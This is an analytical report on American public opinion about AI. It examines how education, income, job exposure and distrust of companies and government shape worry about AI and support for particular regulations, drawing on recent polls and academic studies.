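American employment data show that changes within the same occupations differed by age and education. Dominski and colleagues compared occupations between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026. Occupations whose AI exposure had risen more did not lose total employment relative to others. But their number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for every 12-point rise in exposure, roughly the gap between an average office job and an average computer job. The decline was mainly among those without a degree, and mostly in office and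 customer service work. Graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time positions in the same occupations, though unemployment among graduates also rose by about half a percentage point.

Non-graduates therefore have reason to worry, even though their jobs are less exposed on average. A young call-center worker without a degree and a senior analyst may both have highly exposed jobs, but the call-center worker belongs to the group whose numbers have fallen. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had worked in these occupations, so employers were probably hiring fewer people rather than laying off more. A survey question about losing one's current job does not capture this harm, because it falls on people who were never hired.

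Researchers dispute whether AI caused the decline, so workers have little firm evidence for judging their own prospects. Many exposed jobs can be done from home, and remote work changed hiring at about the same time. When Dominski and colleagues adjusted for how common remote work was in each occupation, the decline among young workers shrank by up to half. In British data, Henseke and colleagues found that new job adverts fell more in exposed occupations after 2022, but the difference disappeared once they adjusted for remote work.

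Some workers may also be thinking of technologies that the exposure scores here don't cover. The scores measure what generative AI can do, mainly with text and images. A truck driver's job scores low, but the driver may be thinking of self-driving vehicles, and a warehouse worker of robots. The British index correlates negatively with robot exposure, so the workers least exposed to chatbots are often the most exposed to robots. If progress in AI also makes robots more capable, today's scores will understate the risk to manual jobs.

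Most manual workers in Quinnipiac's poll were not worried about AI taking their jobs, though robots and self-driving vehicles could explain why some were. The poll's wording may have contributed to the lack of worry. Before asking about jobs, the interviewers described AI as technology for tasks such as "creating text, images, and making decisions", which sounds more like office work than driving or lifting. More manual workers might have been concerned if the poll had mentioned robots.

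How much people worry should also depend on what would happen after they lost their job. Suppose an office worker sees a 40% chance of being replaced and expects to need two months to find similar work, while a machine operator sees a 20% chance and expects to need six. The expected time out of work is 0.8 months for the office worker (0.4 × 2) and 1.2 months for the operator (0.2 × 6). The operator therefore has more reason to worry, even though the office worker is twice as likely to be replaced. Savings also matter, because they determine how long a household can manage without the lost wages.

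Jacobs' survey offers some support for this distinction. Workers who valued their jobs mainly for status saw a relatively high risk that AI would affect their work, but were also the most confident of finding a comparable job elsewhere. Jacobs did not test whether this confidence explains the difference between white-collar and manual workers. Attachment to work doesn't seem to explain it, because people in both groups were about equally likely to value their jobs for reasons other than pay.

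Using AI could make workers more worried about their jobs, if they see it draft a report in seconds, or less worried, if they have to correct the report. In Quinnipiac's poll, 49% of white-collar and 18% of blue-collar workers used AI in their jobs, so white-collar workers are more likely to have had either experience. Among Indians in Jacobs' survey, people who used AI at work saw a greater threat to their own jobs than other workers did, but a smaller threat to society. A single survey cannot show whether using AI changed their minds.

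Many graduates also expect AI to make their work better. In June 2026, Ipsos' *American workers assess AI impact*, a survey for the progressive advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, found that nearly half of workers with a college degree believed AI would help with their work and improve their job, compared with one in five of those with a high-school education or less. Respondents were gloomier about workers in general. When Ipsos (2026) asked them to choose between two descriptions of AI's effect, 67% thought it would make the worker experience worse by eliminating jobs and adding pressure, while 30% thought it would make the experience better by freeing up time. A graduate can therefore have a job that is highly exposed to AI, expect AI to harm workers in general, and still expect it to improve their own job.

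## How do income and financial insecurity shape views of AI?

People in the richest American households are much more optimistic about AI than everyone else. On several questions, the gap between the richest and poorest households is larger than the gap between education levels. Economic insecurity could explain part of this, but most AI polls ask about income and not about savings or debts.

### The income divide

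The table shows answers from the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026 by annual household income. The last two columns give the differences, in percentage points, between the lowest and highest income bands and between non-graduates and graduates.

| Answer, March 2026 | Under $50,000 | $50,000–$100,000 | $100,000–$200,000 | Over $200,000 | Lowest minus highest band | Non-graduates minus graduates |
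|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good in daily life | 60% | 55% | 55% | 41% | +19 | +7 |
| More harm than good in health care | 54% | 45% | 45% | 29% | +25 | +8 |
| More harm than good in education | 62% | 63% | 71% | 62% | 0 | 0 |
| Very or somewhat excited about AI | 29% | 35% | 36% | 52% | −23 | −12 |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 79% | 84% | 83% | 76% | +3 | −9 |
| Very concerned about own job (employed adults) | 14% | 12% | 8% | 6% | +8 | +5 |
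| Very or somewhat concerned about own job (employed adults) | 30% | 32% | 31% | 21% | +9 | 0 |

Income matters most for the benefits people expect from AI. In health care, 66% of people in the top income band expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 34% in the lowest. General concern about AI hardly varies with income, so richer people seem to be nearly as uneasy as others but to expect more benefits.

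Most of these gaps appear only at the highest incomes. People in households earning $100,000 to $200,000 were nearly as likely to expect harm in daily life as those in households under $50,000. Strong worry about one's own job, however, falls gradually as income rises.

The top band is also the smallest. If it had 150 respondents and the lowest band had 350, chance could produce a gap of up to about 12 points when percentages are near 50. The gaps on daily life and health care are well above that. The 8-point gap in strong worry about one's own job is borderline, because it includes only employed people.

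Comparing the top and bottom income bands exaggerates the importance of income relative to education, because it leaves out everyone in the middle, while the comparison by degree includes all adults. A fairer comparison would split income into two groups at $100,000. If the top band is half the size of each of the others, about 57% of people below that line and 50% of people above it expected more harm in daily life, a 7-point gap that equals the education gap. On health care, the gap would be about 10 points, compared with 8 for education. In this poll, income divides opinion more than a degree does mainly because the top income band is a small, optimistic group.

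Education can explain only a little of that group's optimism. Suppose 80% of people in the top income band have a degree, compared with 20% in the lowest. A 7-point education gap would produce an income gap of about 4 points (0.6 × 7), far less than the 19 points in the poll. This estimate is rough because the published tables do not break down answers by income and education together.

Views followed income more consistently a year earlier. In the Quinnipiac University Poll of April 2025, the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives fell with each step up the income scale.

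| More harm than good in daily life | Under $50,000 | $50,000–$100,000 | $100,000–$200,000 | Over $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 59% | 46% | 37% | 30% |
| March 2026 | 60% | 55% | 55% | 41% |
| Change (points) | +1 | +9 | +18 | +11 |

Splitting income at $100,000 in the same way gives a gap of about 18 points in 2025, compared with 12 for education, so income divided people more that year even on the fairer comparison. Since then, pessimism has risen in better-off households and hardly changed in the poorest, where it was already high. The 18-point rise among households earning $100,000 to $200,000 is too large to be due to chance, but the 11-point rise in the small group above $200,000 could be.

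Opinion changed most in the $100,000 to $200,000 income band, and fear for one's own job does not explain why. The share of workers in that band who were at least somewhat concerned about their job rose by 6 points, about the same as in the lowest and highest bands. These households also became more pessimistic about AI in education, where the share expecting more harm rose from 55% to 71%. Their views may therefore have changed more because of AI's effects on society than because of their own finances.

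### How insecurity could produce the divide

The insecurity explanation is that a setback does more harm to a household with few resources, and that the gains from AI go mainly to people who are already well off.

Suppose two workers each take home $3,500 a month and spend $3,000. Each has a 10% chance of losing their job to AI and being out of work for four months, with no unemployment benefits, so each has an expected income loss of $1,400 (0.1 × 4 × $3,500). One has $15,000 in savings and could cover all four months. The other has $2,000, enough for about three weeks, and would then have to borrow or miss rent. The second worker has more reason to worry, although both have the same income and the same risk of losing their job.

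The whole argument can take the form of a simple sum:

expected benefit = *G* − *p* × *L* × *c*,

where *G* is what a person expects to gain from AI, *p* is the chance of losing work, *L* is the income they would lose, and *c* is how much each lost dollar would hurt. Savings and public benefits lower *c*, while debt raises it. Owning shares in companies that profit from AI raises *G*, as does having a job in which AI makes a skilled person more productive.

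If *c* matters, people with small savings should worry more than others with the same income, education and job risk. The difference should be clearest in strong worry about their own jobs. The Quinnipiac results are consistent with this, since strong job worry declines with income while total job worry is flat up to $200,000. They do not test it directly, because the tables do not break down responses by savings or debt.

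A public safety net should also reduce worry. The National Memo's *Why Do Americans Fear The Advent Of AI*, an opinion column, argues that Americans are more afraid of AI than people in other rich countries partly because they have a weaker safety net. In Jacobs's four-country survey, Danes were the least afraid that AI would replace them, and Denmark combines easy hiring and firing with generous support for people who lose their jobs. This is weak evidence that the safety net is the reason, because Denmark differs from the other three countries in many other ways.

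Unemployment is a more direct sign of insecurity than income. In the Ipsos survey for Groundwork Collaborative, 41% of unemployed respondents said AI had already had a negative effect on their field, according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026). Some may have lost work because of AI, while others may have blamed it for a job search that was failing for other reasons.

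If optimism instead depends on expected gains from AI, it should be highest among people who own shares or use AI in skilled work. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 62% of workers in the top income band used AI in their jobs, compared with 11% in the lowest. Share ownership is also concentrated among the rich. Both patterns may explain why opinion changes so sharply above $200,000. If savings were the main reason, optimism should have risen more steadily with income, because a household on $150,000 usually has much more saved than one on $40,000.

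People also need time and money to become skilled users. The nonprofit Jobs for the Future (JFF) surveyed more than 3,000 Americans in November 2025 for *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026). Limited time was a barrier to learning more about AI for 37% of respondents, and the high cost of courses and tools was a barrier for 33%. The share who thought AI did more good than harm to people's ability to find jobs, build wealth and secure their quality of life fell from 45% in 2024 to 38% in 2025, while the share who thought it did more harm rose from 41% to 44%. This question comes closer than most to measuring expected economic mobility, although it concerns society as a whole and not the respondent's own prospects.

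Insecurity should matter most where AI affects a household's finances. There was no income gap on education in March 2026, as this would predict. The April 2025 poll asked whether people would be comfortable with AI in four other roles:

| Comfortable with AI being used to… | Under $50,000 | Over $200,000 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen loan applications | 21% | 43% | 22 |
| Screen job applications | 24% | 44% | 20 |
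| Screen health insurance claims | 15% | 32% | 17 |
| Help police identify suspects | 51% | 56% | 5 |

The three large gaps all involve decisions about a person's money or work. A rejected loan or claim does more damage to someone with no savings, and people on low incomes may also expect more rejections. Either would make them less comfortable with letting a machine decide.

Views of AI in health care are harder to interpret. In March 2026, 20% of people in the lowest income band said they would rely solely on a human to read medical scans even if AI were proven more accurate, compared with 8% in the highest. Money does not obviously explain that difference, but unfamiliarity with AI might, because 24% of the lowest band said they knew hardly anything about it, compared with 8% of the highest. Poorer people may also have worries that are tied to money, such as that insurers will use AI to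 refuse claims, or that they will get a chatbot while richer patients see a doctor.

### Does insecurity create demand for redistribution?

Political economists often treat the welfare state as a form of insurance. On this view, workers who notice that automation puts their incomes at risk want the government to redistribute more in case they need help themselves.

The best evidence for this comes from an earlier wave of automation. *Automation and the Welfare State* (Thewissen and Rueda, 2019) analyzed answers from 64,639 people in 17 European countries between 2002 and 2012. Respondents rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that the government should reduce differences in income. Thewissen and Rueda scored each person's occupation by how routine its tasks were, because computers could most easily take over routine work. Office clerks had the highest score, while general managers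 and drivers had the lowest.

People in more routine occupations were slightly more in favor of redistribution than people in less routine ones with the same education, income, age and other characteristics. An increase of one standard deviation in the routine score, roughly the difference between a building worker and a machine operator, raised support by 0.05 points. This effect is small relative to the average of 3.66, but comparable with that of education, where about four more years of schooling lowered support by 0.07 points. The result held when Thewissen and Rueda also adjusted for job stability, measured by whether people had a temporary contract.

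The effect of routine work was larger for people with higher incomes. Thewissen and Rueda's estimates imply that one unit of the routine score raises support for redistribution by about

0.013 + 0.026 × *y*,

where *y* is a person's household income as a multiple of the national average. The effect is therefore 0.026 points at half the average income and 0.059 points at 1.75 times the average. For people with less than a quarter of the average income, it was not statistically significant.

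The insecurity explanation seems to predict the opposite, since the same risk should worry people more when they have less to fall back on. Thewissen and Rueda argue that people with higher incomes have more to lose. Poorer people also favored redistribution more whatever their occupation, so the risk of automation may have added little to their existing support. In either case, automation risk could bring some well-paid workers closer to the views of the poor. This may matter for AI, which affects office jobs more than earlier automation did.

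Surveys like these cannot show that the risk itself changed people's minds, so researchers have run experiments in which they give some respondents information about automation and compare their answers with a control group's. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist then at MIT, ran three. According to Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019), making people more aware of automation did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it or reduce their opposition to globalization. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reported that participants kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was the greater threat to jobs. The information did correct their beliefs about the risk.

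Null results like these do not rule out a small effect. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of about 1, an experiment needs roughly 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 points. An experiment could easily miss an effect as small as the one in Thewissen and Rueda's data.

Other experiments have had different results. Golin and Rauh (2022), in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, told a representative sample of American workers about the probability of job loss, and found that workers' perceived risk affected their preferences for redistribution and their intention to join a union. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific findings on automation and jobs. The findings reduced their worry, but shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs. Someone who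 thought job loss very likely might learn that the risk is moderate and want less protection, while someone who had never considered the risk might want more. If the two groups are similar in size, the average effect will be close to zero even though many people have changed their minds.

Workers who feel threatened by new technology may want it slowed down rather than more financial help. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found that Spanish respondents who were worried about technology were more likely to support slowing it down, but found little evidence that they wanted more compensation for workers.

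In *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia tested the effect of using generative AI, which might make the risk feel more real than reading about it. In July 2023, they asked 1,041 working-age British adults to improve an email, judge two opposing texts about a universal basic income, and answer questions about a difficult passage. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

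| Answer after the tasks | Without ChatGPT | Effect of being assigned to use it |
|---|---|---|
| AI or other technology will probably replace my job | 19% | −3 points (not significant) |
| I will probably lose my job for lack of technological skill | 9% | 0 points |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 62% | +9 points |
| Government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | −8 points |
| Government should ensure training for all who want it (1–5) | 4.13 | +0.21 |
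| Government should ensure a job for all who want one (1–5) | 3.82 | +0.14 (borderline) |
| Government should ensure a reasonable living standard for the unemployed (1–5) | 4.03 | +0.13 (borderline) |

People who used ChatGPT thus became more supportive of government help without becoming more afraid for their own jobs. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that they were thinking of other workers, who might lose out through no fault of their own. Another possible reason is that one task was about basic income, and participants who asked ChatGPT to judge the texts may have been influenced by what it wrote about social policy.

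The effects differed by education in a way that better fits the insecurity explanation. Among people without a university degree, the share who expected to lose their job for lack of technological skill was 6% in the control group and 14% among those who used ChatGPT. Among graduates, it was 11% and 8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Using ChatGPT also raised non-graduates' support for guaranteed jobs by about 0.45 points, but had almost no effect on graduates' support. But only about 210 participants had no degree, and all participants already had ChatGPT accounts, so these results may not hold for less educated workers in general.

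In the published version, *Rage against the machine?* (2025), Haslberger and colleagues argue that governments have a chance to expand training while it is still unclear who will win and lose from AI. That uncertainty may not last. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* acknowledges that as more companies use AI, workers may see more risk to themselves and self-interest could become more important. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of American workers concerned that AI could make their own job obsolete has already risen, from 21% in April 2025 to 30% in March 2026.

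Americans also seem open to sharing the gains from AI more widely. In a poll that former White House economic adviser Bharat Ramamurti describes in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*, the most common view was that every citizen should own an equal share of robots and AI systems. Even more people wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Respondents preferred a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collaborative, who sees attitudes to AI as a new class divide, likewise told reporters that a basic income was not the answer, but that a public stake in AI companies could be part of one.

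Jacobs' survey, which asked workers how much guaranteed income they would need to leave their jobs, suggests why a basic income might disappoint people at every income level. About a fifth would not leave even for 120% of their salary, and this share was similar among workers with low (21%), middle (18%) and high (22%) incomes. Workers who thought AI was more likely to take their job would accept somewhat less money to leave. Workers who valued work mainly for its pay supported redistribution the most, even after Jacobs adjusted for income, education and occupation.

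## Who distrusts AI companies and the government?

Most Americans trust neither AI companies nor the government, but any plan to regulate AI or share its profits relies on at least one of them. In recent polls, graduates are more likely than non-graduates to think that AI's developers do not represent their interests and that the government does too little to regulate AI, while non-graduates are more likely to distrust what AI tells them. These polls mostly contradict the common claim that people without a degree distrust AI's developers the most.

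The table shows answers from the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll by degree and for the lowest and highest income bands.

| Answer, March 2026 | Four-year degree | No four-year degree | Under $50,000 | Over $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's information can hardly ever be trusted | 19% | 32% | 36% | 17% |
| The people leading AI development do not represent my interests | 54% | 43% | 45% | 48% |
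| I don't know enough to say whether they do | 40% | 49% | 48% | 42% |
| Businesses are not transparent enough about their use of AI | 81% | 74% | 76% | 74% |
| The government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80% | 71% | 74% | 75% |

The education gaps are unlikely to be due to chance alone, although the transparency gap is borderline. Among the income gaps, only the 19-point difference in trust in AI's information is clearly too large to be chance. People on low incomes are therefore more suspicious of AI's answers than the rich are, but about equally critical of companies and the government.

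### Trust in AI's answers

In Quinnipiac's poll, only 22% of graduates and 19% of non-graduates thought they could trust AI's information most or almost all of the time. Most graduates (58%) chose "only some of the time", compared with 44% of non-graduates. Non-graduates were more likely than graduates to choose "hardly ever". Graduates who chose "only some of the time" may use AI but check what it tells them, since that answer fairly describes a tool that is often right and sometimes badly wrong.

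The differences are larger in NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), which asked 1,090 adults in November 2025 how much they trusted information from AI.

| Group | Some or a lot of trust | Not much trust | No trust at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 41% | 34% | 25% |
| Some college | 48% | 30% | 22% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Income under $30,000 | 35% | 31% | 35% |
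| $30,000 to $60,000 | 48% | 33% | 20% |
| $60,000 to $100,000 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| $100,000 or more | 58% | 30% | 11% |

In NORC's data, trust rises with each step in education and income, and most of the income difference lies below $60,000. People in the poorest households are especially likely to have no trust at all. In Quinnipiac's polls, by contrast, optimism about AI rose most sharply above $200,000. NORC's top income band starts at $100,000, so its data can't show whether trust rises further among the very rich.

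NORC suggests that education increases trust because it helps people understand AI's limitations, but the survey did not measure understanding. Educated people are also more likely to use AI, and people who use AI tend to trust it more. Among people who never used AI in their personal lives, 43% had no trust in its information, compared with 2% of daily users. Some non-users may avoid AI because they distrust it. In a February survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 45% of adults who did not use chatbots said that doubts about accuracy were a major reason.

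### Companies and their leaders

In Quinnipiac's March poll, only 4% of graduates and 5% of non-graduates thought that the people leading AI development represent their interests. Among those who gave an opinion, 93% of graduates and 90% of non-graduates said these leaders do not. The 11-point education gap in the table therefore comes almost entirely from non-graduates who felt they did not know enough to judge.

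These uncertain answers differ from mild distrust. People who have not thought about AI developers could still come to trust them or not, while those who already distrust them would have to change their minds. Of the people who said they knew hardly anything about AI, 69% could not say whether its developers represented them, compared with 27% of those who said they knew a great deal. Most of the second group (64%) answered negatively, but the first group would not necessarily come to agree if they learned more.

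The wording also encouraged uncertainty, because interviewers asked people whether they knew enough to say. By contrast, a May poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026) asked whether AI companies were trying to achieve each of four goals and allowed only yes or no answers. CBS published the education split for white adults only, which leaves out more than a third of the sample.

| AI companies are trying to… | White graduates | White non-graduates | Education gap (points) |
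|---|---|---|---|
| Give themselves more power | 82% | 79% | +3 |
| Replace human workers with AI | 80% | 77% | +3 |
| Make scientific and medical advances | 76% | 72% | +4 |
| Make tasks easier for people | 75% | 64% | +11 |

Chance could easily produce a gap of 3 or 4 points here. When people had to choose, white adults with and without degrees were about equally likely to think that companies wanted power or wanted to replace workers. The one clear gap is that fewer non-graduates believed companies were trying to make life easier. This is the best evidence for the claim that non-graduates distrust developers more.

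Trust in the leaders of AI companies is very low. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% of adults had no trust in them at all and another 29% answered "not so much". Yet many Americans have no opinion of individual leaders. Tech Oversight (2026), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, published a January poll of about 1,800 people in which 44% had no opinion of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Another 30% had an unfavorable opinion and 26% a favorable one. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was much better known, with only 18% giving no opinion, and 49% viewed him unfavorably.

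If both polls describe the same public, at least 18% of adults distrust the leaders of AI companies without having an opinion of Altman (74 + 44 − 100). Some of them may be thinking of other executives. Others may be expressing a view of big business or the very rich that they would apply to the leaders of almost any large industry.

### The government's ability and its will

A government may fail to control AI because it lacks the expertise or legal power, or because its leaders don't want to. Polls seldom separate these reasons. Pew's question is about ability. In February, 67% of U.S. adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024. Fewer, 59% in both polls, had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

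Part of the rise probably reflects the change of president in January 2025. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), Democrats now doubt the government's ability to regulate AI more than Republicans do, a reversal of the earlier pattern. This could happen without any change in the government's technical competence, because people who say that the government can't regulate AI may partly mean that they don't expect the current administration to try.

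CBS asked whether government policy will make sure that AI is used in appropriate ways, a question that covers both the government's ability and its will. Two-thirds of adults thought it probably or certainly would not, and CBS News reported that majorities at every education level held this view. Among white adults, 72% of graduates and 67% of non-graduates were doubtful, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between parties was much larger, with 80% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans doubtful.

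Quinnipiac's question about whether the government is doing enough comes closer to measuring views of its will to act, because it asks about effort. Among people who gave an opinion, 90% of graduates thought the government was doing too little, compared with 82% of non-graduates, so uncertainty does not explain the gap. Graduates are more likely to be Democrats, who are especially critical, so party explains some of the difference.

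An academic survey from 2023 asked 1,099 American adults about trust and power separately, having them rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 7 (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*). Agreement that governments have the power to enforce AI regulations effectively averaged 4.8, above the midpoint of 4. But when people rated how far they trusted different parts of AI systems, governments averaged only 3.1 and companies 3.4. Many Americans apparently believed that governments could regulate AI but did not trust them. The questions were about governments in general, so some people may not have had the federal government in mind.

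One possible reason is that politicians and the industry are close. Tech Oversight reminded poll respondents that President Trump had hosted Altman, Zuckerberg and other technology leaders at a White House dinner in September 2025. Given two views of such events, 42% chose the view that they let technology companies exert undue influence on policymakers. Tech Oversight, which campaigns on the issue, wrote the question, but it also offered the opposing view that the events let policymakers hear from private industry.

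### Distrust of AI or of institutions in general?

Low trust in AI companies may have little to do with AI. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) calculated net trust, the share of people who trust an entity minus the share who do not. Only people themselves (+16), their family (+7) and their friends (+5) had positive scores. All other entities, including news organizations and AI companies, had negative scores, and AI companies did not have the lowest.

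Bullock and colleagues' data also suggest that some people are more trusting than others in general. Trust in governments had a correlation of 0.68 with trust in AI companies and 0.62 with trust in AI technology, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Someone who distrusts AI companies is therefore likely to distrust the government too, even though companies and governments would often be on opposite sides of a dispute over regulation.

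In Quinnipiac's poll, non-graduates were more negative than graduates about AI's answers but less negative about companies and the government, so general distrust of institutions does not explain the education gaps. It does not explain the income results either, because only trust in AI's answers varied clearly with income.

General distrust could still account for some of the uncertain answers. A person who no longer trusts politicians or big companies may see no point in forming a view of AI developers, and so may tell an interviewer that they don't know enough. The polls cannot distinguish this person from someone who has never thought about the subject.

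### Which kind of distrust predicts support for restrictions?

Bullock and colleagues tested how trust relates to support for slowing AI development and for banning some kinds of AI. Three questions measured support for a slowdown through public campaigns or government regulation. Three more measured support for bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centers large enough to train it, and on sentient AI. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 4.8 for slowing down and 4.7 for bans.

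The researchers then estimated the effect of each kind of trust, holding constant the other kinds, age, gender, income, education and other characteristics. In a second analysis, they also held constant how risky people thought AI was. The table gives the change in support, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation rise in the measure in each row. One standard deviation of support is about 1.6 points on the seven-point scale.

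| Rise of one standard deviation in… | Slowing AI | Banning some AI | Slowing AI, adjusted for perceived risk | Banning some AI, adjusted for perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | +0.23 | +0.20 | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | | +0.49 | +0.59 |

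Perceived risk was the best predictor of people's views. Of the three kinds of trust, trust in the technology itself had the strongest relationship with those views. Distrust of companies was associated with support for slowing AI down. It was also associated with support for bans, but not after the researchers adjusted for perceived risk, so people who distrust companies may favor bans only because they also tend to think AI is dangerous.

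Bullock and colleagues detected no effect of education on support for either policy. The education gaps in trust may offset each other. Non-graduates distrust AI more and graduates have a lower opinion of developers, and either attitude would increase support for restrictions. Bullock and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the gaps in recent polls may not have existed in 2023.

The figures for government trust only partly measure trust, because they average three answers, two of which are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Using only the trust question reduced the effect on support for a slowdown from 0.23 to 0.09. Whether people think regulation could work may matter more than whether they trust the government to carry it out.

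### Distrusting both sides

People who distrust both AI companies and the government have a reason to want the companies regulated, but they doubt the regulator. Based on Pew's figures, this group makes up between 26% (59 + 67 − 100) and 59% of adults. If the two kinds of distrust were unrelated, the share would be about 40% (0.59 × 0.67). People who distrust one tend to distrust the other, so the true share is probably between 40% and 59%.

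Support for regulation should depend on how much harm people expect from companies and how likely they think the government is to prevent it. Suppose one person expects unregulated companies to do 60 units of harm and gives regulation a 30% chance of preventing it, for an expected benefit of 18 units (0.3 × 60). Another person, who trusts both companies and the government more, expects 20 units of harm and gives regulation a 60% chance, for an expected benefit of 12 units (0.6 × 20). The first person expects more benefit from regulation despite having less faith in it. If that person gave regulation only a 10% chance, the expected benefit would fall to 6 units, less than the second person's.

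In Bullock and colleagues' results, people with little trust in companies, AI or government favored restrictions more than people with a lot of trust in all three. Distrust of government went with less support for restrictions, but distrust of companies and of AI went with more, and the combined difference was larger. Someone one standard deviation below average on all three kinds of trust would support slowing AI down by 0.41 standard deviations more than someone with average trust (0.27 + 0.37 − 0.23), or about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale. Their support for bans would be about 0.5 points higher.

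Overall, people in the study who trusted governments more were less supportive of slowing AI down, with a correlation of −0.28. Most of them also trusted AI and the companies that make it, and so saw less need for a slowdown. Trust in government had a positive effect on support for a slowdown only when comparing people with the same levels of trust in AI and AI companies.

A single survey cannot show that distrust causes support for restrictions, because people who already fear AI may come to distrust the companies that build it. Agreeing with a ban in a survey also commits respondents to nothing, and they did not have to say whether they expected the government to enforce it. Someone who distrusts both the companies and the government might support every restriction in the survey but not campaign for any of them, or might turn to populist politicians who attack both.

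Independent safety standards had 86% support in Quinnipiac's September poll, perhaps because outside supervision appeals to people who distrust both AI companies and the government. Quinnipiac did not specify who would write or enforce the standards, so people could imagine a body they trusted. Support might be lower if a poll named a federal agency or an industry group, because people would then have to judge whether the government or the companies should take the lead.

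## Which groups want AI regulated, and how?

Most Americans, with or without a degree, want more regulation of AI, though the majority is somewhat larger among graduates. The two groups differ more in which rules they prefer. Graduates are more supportive of safety tests, government-led standards and international agreements, while non-graduates are more willing to ban advanced AI outright.

### Shared ground

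Support for regulation was still growing in late 2026. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Even among people who loved AI, 57% wanted more. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports that in the summer, 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% of adults said it was very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI.

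When Navigator Research asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 48% picked independent experts outside the government and the industry, 33% a new federal agency, and 21% AI companies. This fits the broad support for independent safety standards.

The education gap in support for AI regulation is modest. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll, 80% of graduates and 71% of non-graduates thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Income made almost no difference, so the gap does not simply reflect graduates' higher incomes.

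The same poll asked what the government should do about AI-generated images and audio in political ads. Similar shares of graduates (40%) and non-graduates (37%) wanted to ban them, but more graduates (52%) than non-graduates (42%) preferred a milder rule requiring advertisers to disclose them. Answers by income followed the same pattern. Support for a ban was between 34% and 41% in every income band, but only 39% of people in households under $50,000 chose disclosure, compared with 51% to 53% in the higher bands.

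### Rules for advanced AI

The most detailed results by education come from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an AI safety advocacy group. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) reports a June 10–11 online poll of 1,007 likely voters. The table shows support for eight safety measures.

| Answer, June 2026 | Graduates | Non-graduates | Education gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government review before release should be required, not voluntary | 67% | 63% | +4 |
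| Formal safety review, not light-touch oversight | 72% | 65% | +7 |
| Government-led safety standards, not company-led | 68% | 58% | +10 |
| Focus on safety review, not on helping companies develop AI quickly | 75% | 65% | +10 |
| A law requiring safety tests before release | 80% | 66% | +14 |
| Legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | 78% | 64% | +14 |
| Shared safety standards with other countries | 64% | 49% | +15 |
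| A permanent legal basis for the government's AI testing center | 73% | 58% | +15 |

Only 320 of the respondents were graduates, so chance could produce a gap of 8 or 9 points on most of these questions. The gaps on required review and formal review are smaller than that, and the two 10-point gaps are only just above it. The 14- and 15-point gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

Because AIPI campaigns on the issue, the wording of its question matters. It first told respondents that some officials thought too much regulation could "create red tape and slow American innovation", while others thought the most advanced models "may need a safety review process similar to how new drugs are reviewed". Respondents then chose between a formal review before wide release and "light-touch oversight", in which the government would "step in mainly after problems occur".

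This wording presents both sides, but the comparison with medicines probably makes review more attractive, and few people would want a government that acts only after something has gone wrong. Respondents had also just read several questions that mentioned bioweapons and nuclear attacks. The wording and the earlier questions probably raised support for review among both graduates and non-graduates, so the overall percentages are less reliable than the gaps between the two groups.

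The education gap was larger when AIPI presented arguments against a policy. Three statements came with no counterargument, such as that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Between 81% and 87% of each education group agreed with each one, and the gap averaged 3 points. In the eight questions that gave both supporters' and critics' arguments, the gap averaged 11 points. Slightly more than half of that gap was because more non-graduates were opposed, and the rest was because more were unsure.

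Non-graduates may have opposed some proposals more often because critics' arguments persuaded more of them. AIPI mentioned the argument that a permanent testing center could create "unnecessary bureaucracy", and 21% of non-graduates opposed the center, compared with 10% of graduates. It also mentioned the argument that shared international standards could give foreign governments influence over American companies, and 30% of non-graduates opposed the standards, compared with 19% of graduates. But some non-graduates may already have disliked federal agencies or international agreements.

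By contrast, non-graduates were no more likely than graduates to oppose required review. Slightly fewer of them (20%, compared with 24% of graduates) wanted companies to choose whether to submit their models. Support for a requirement was 4 points lower among non-graduates only because more of them were unsure.

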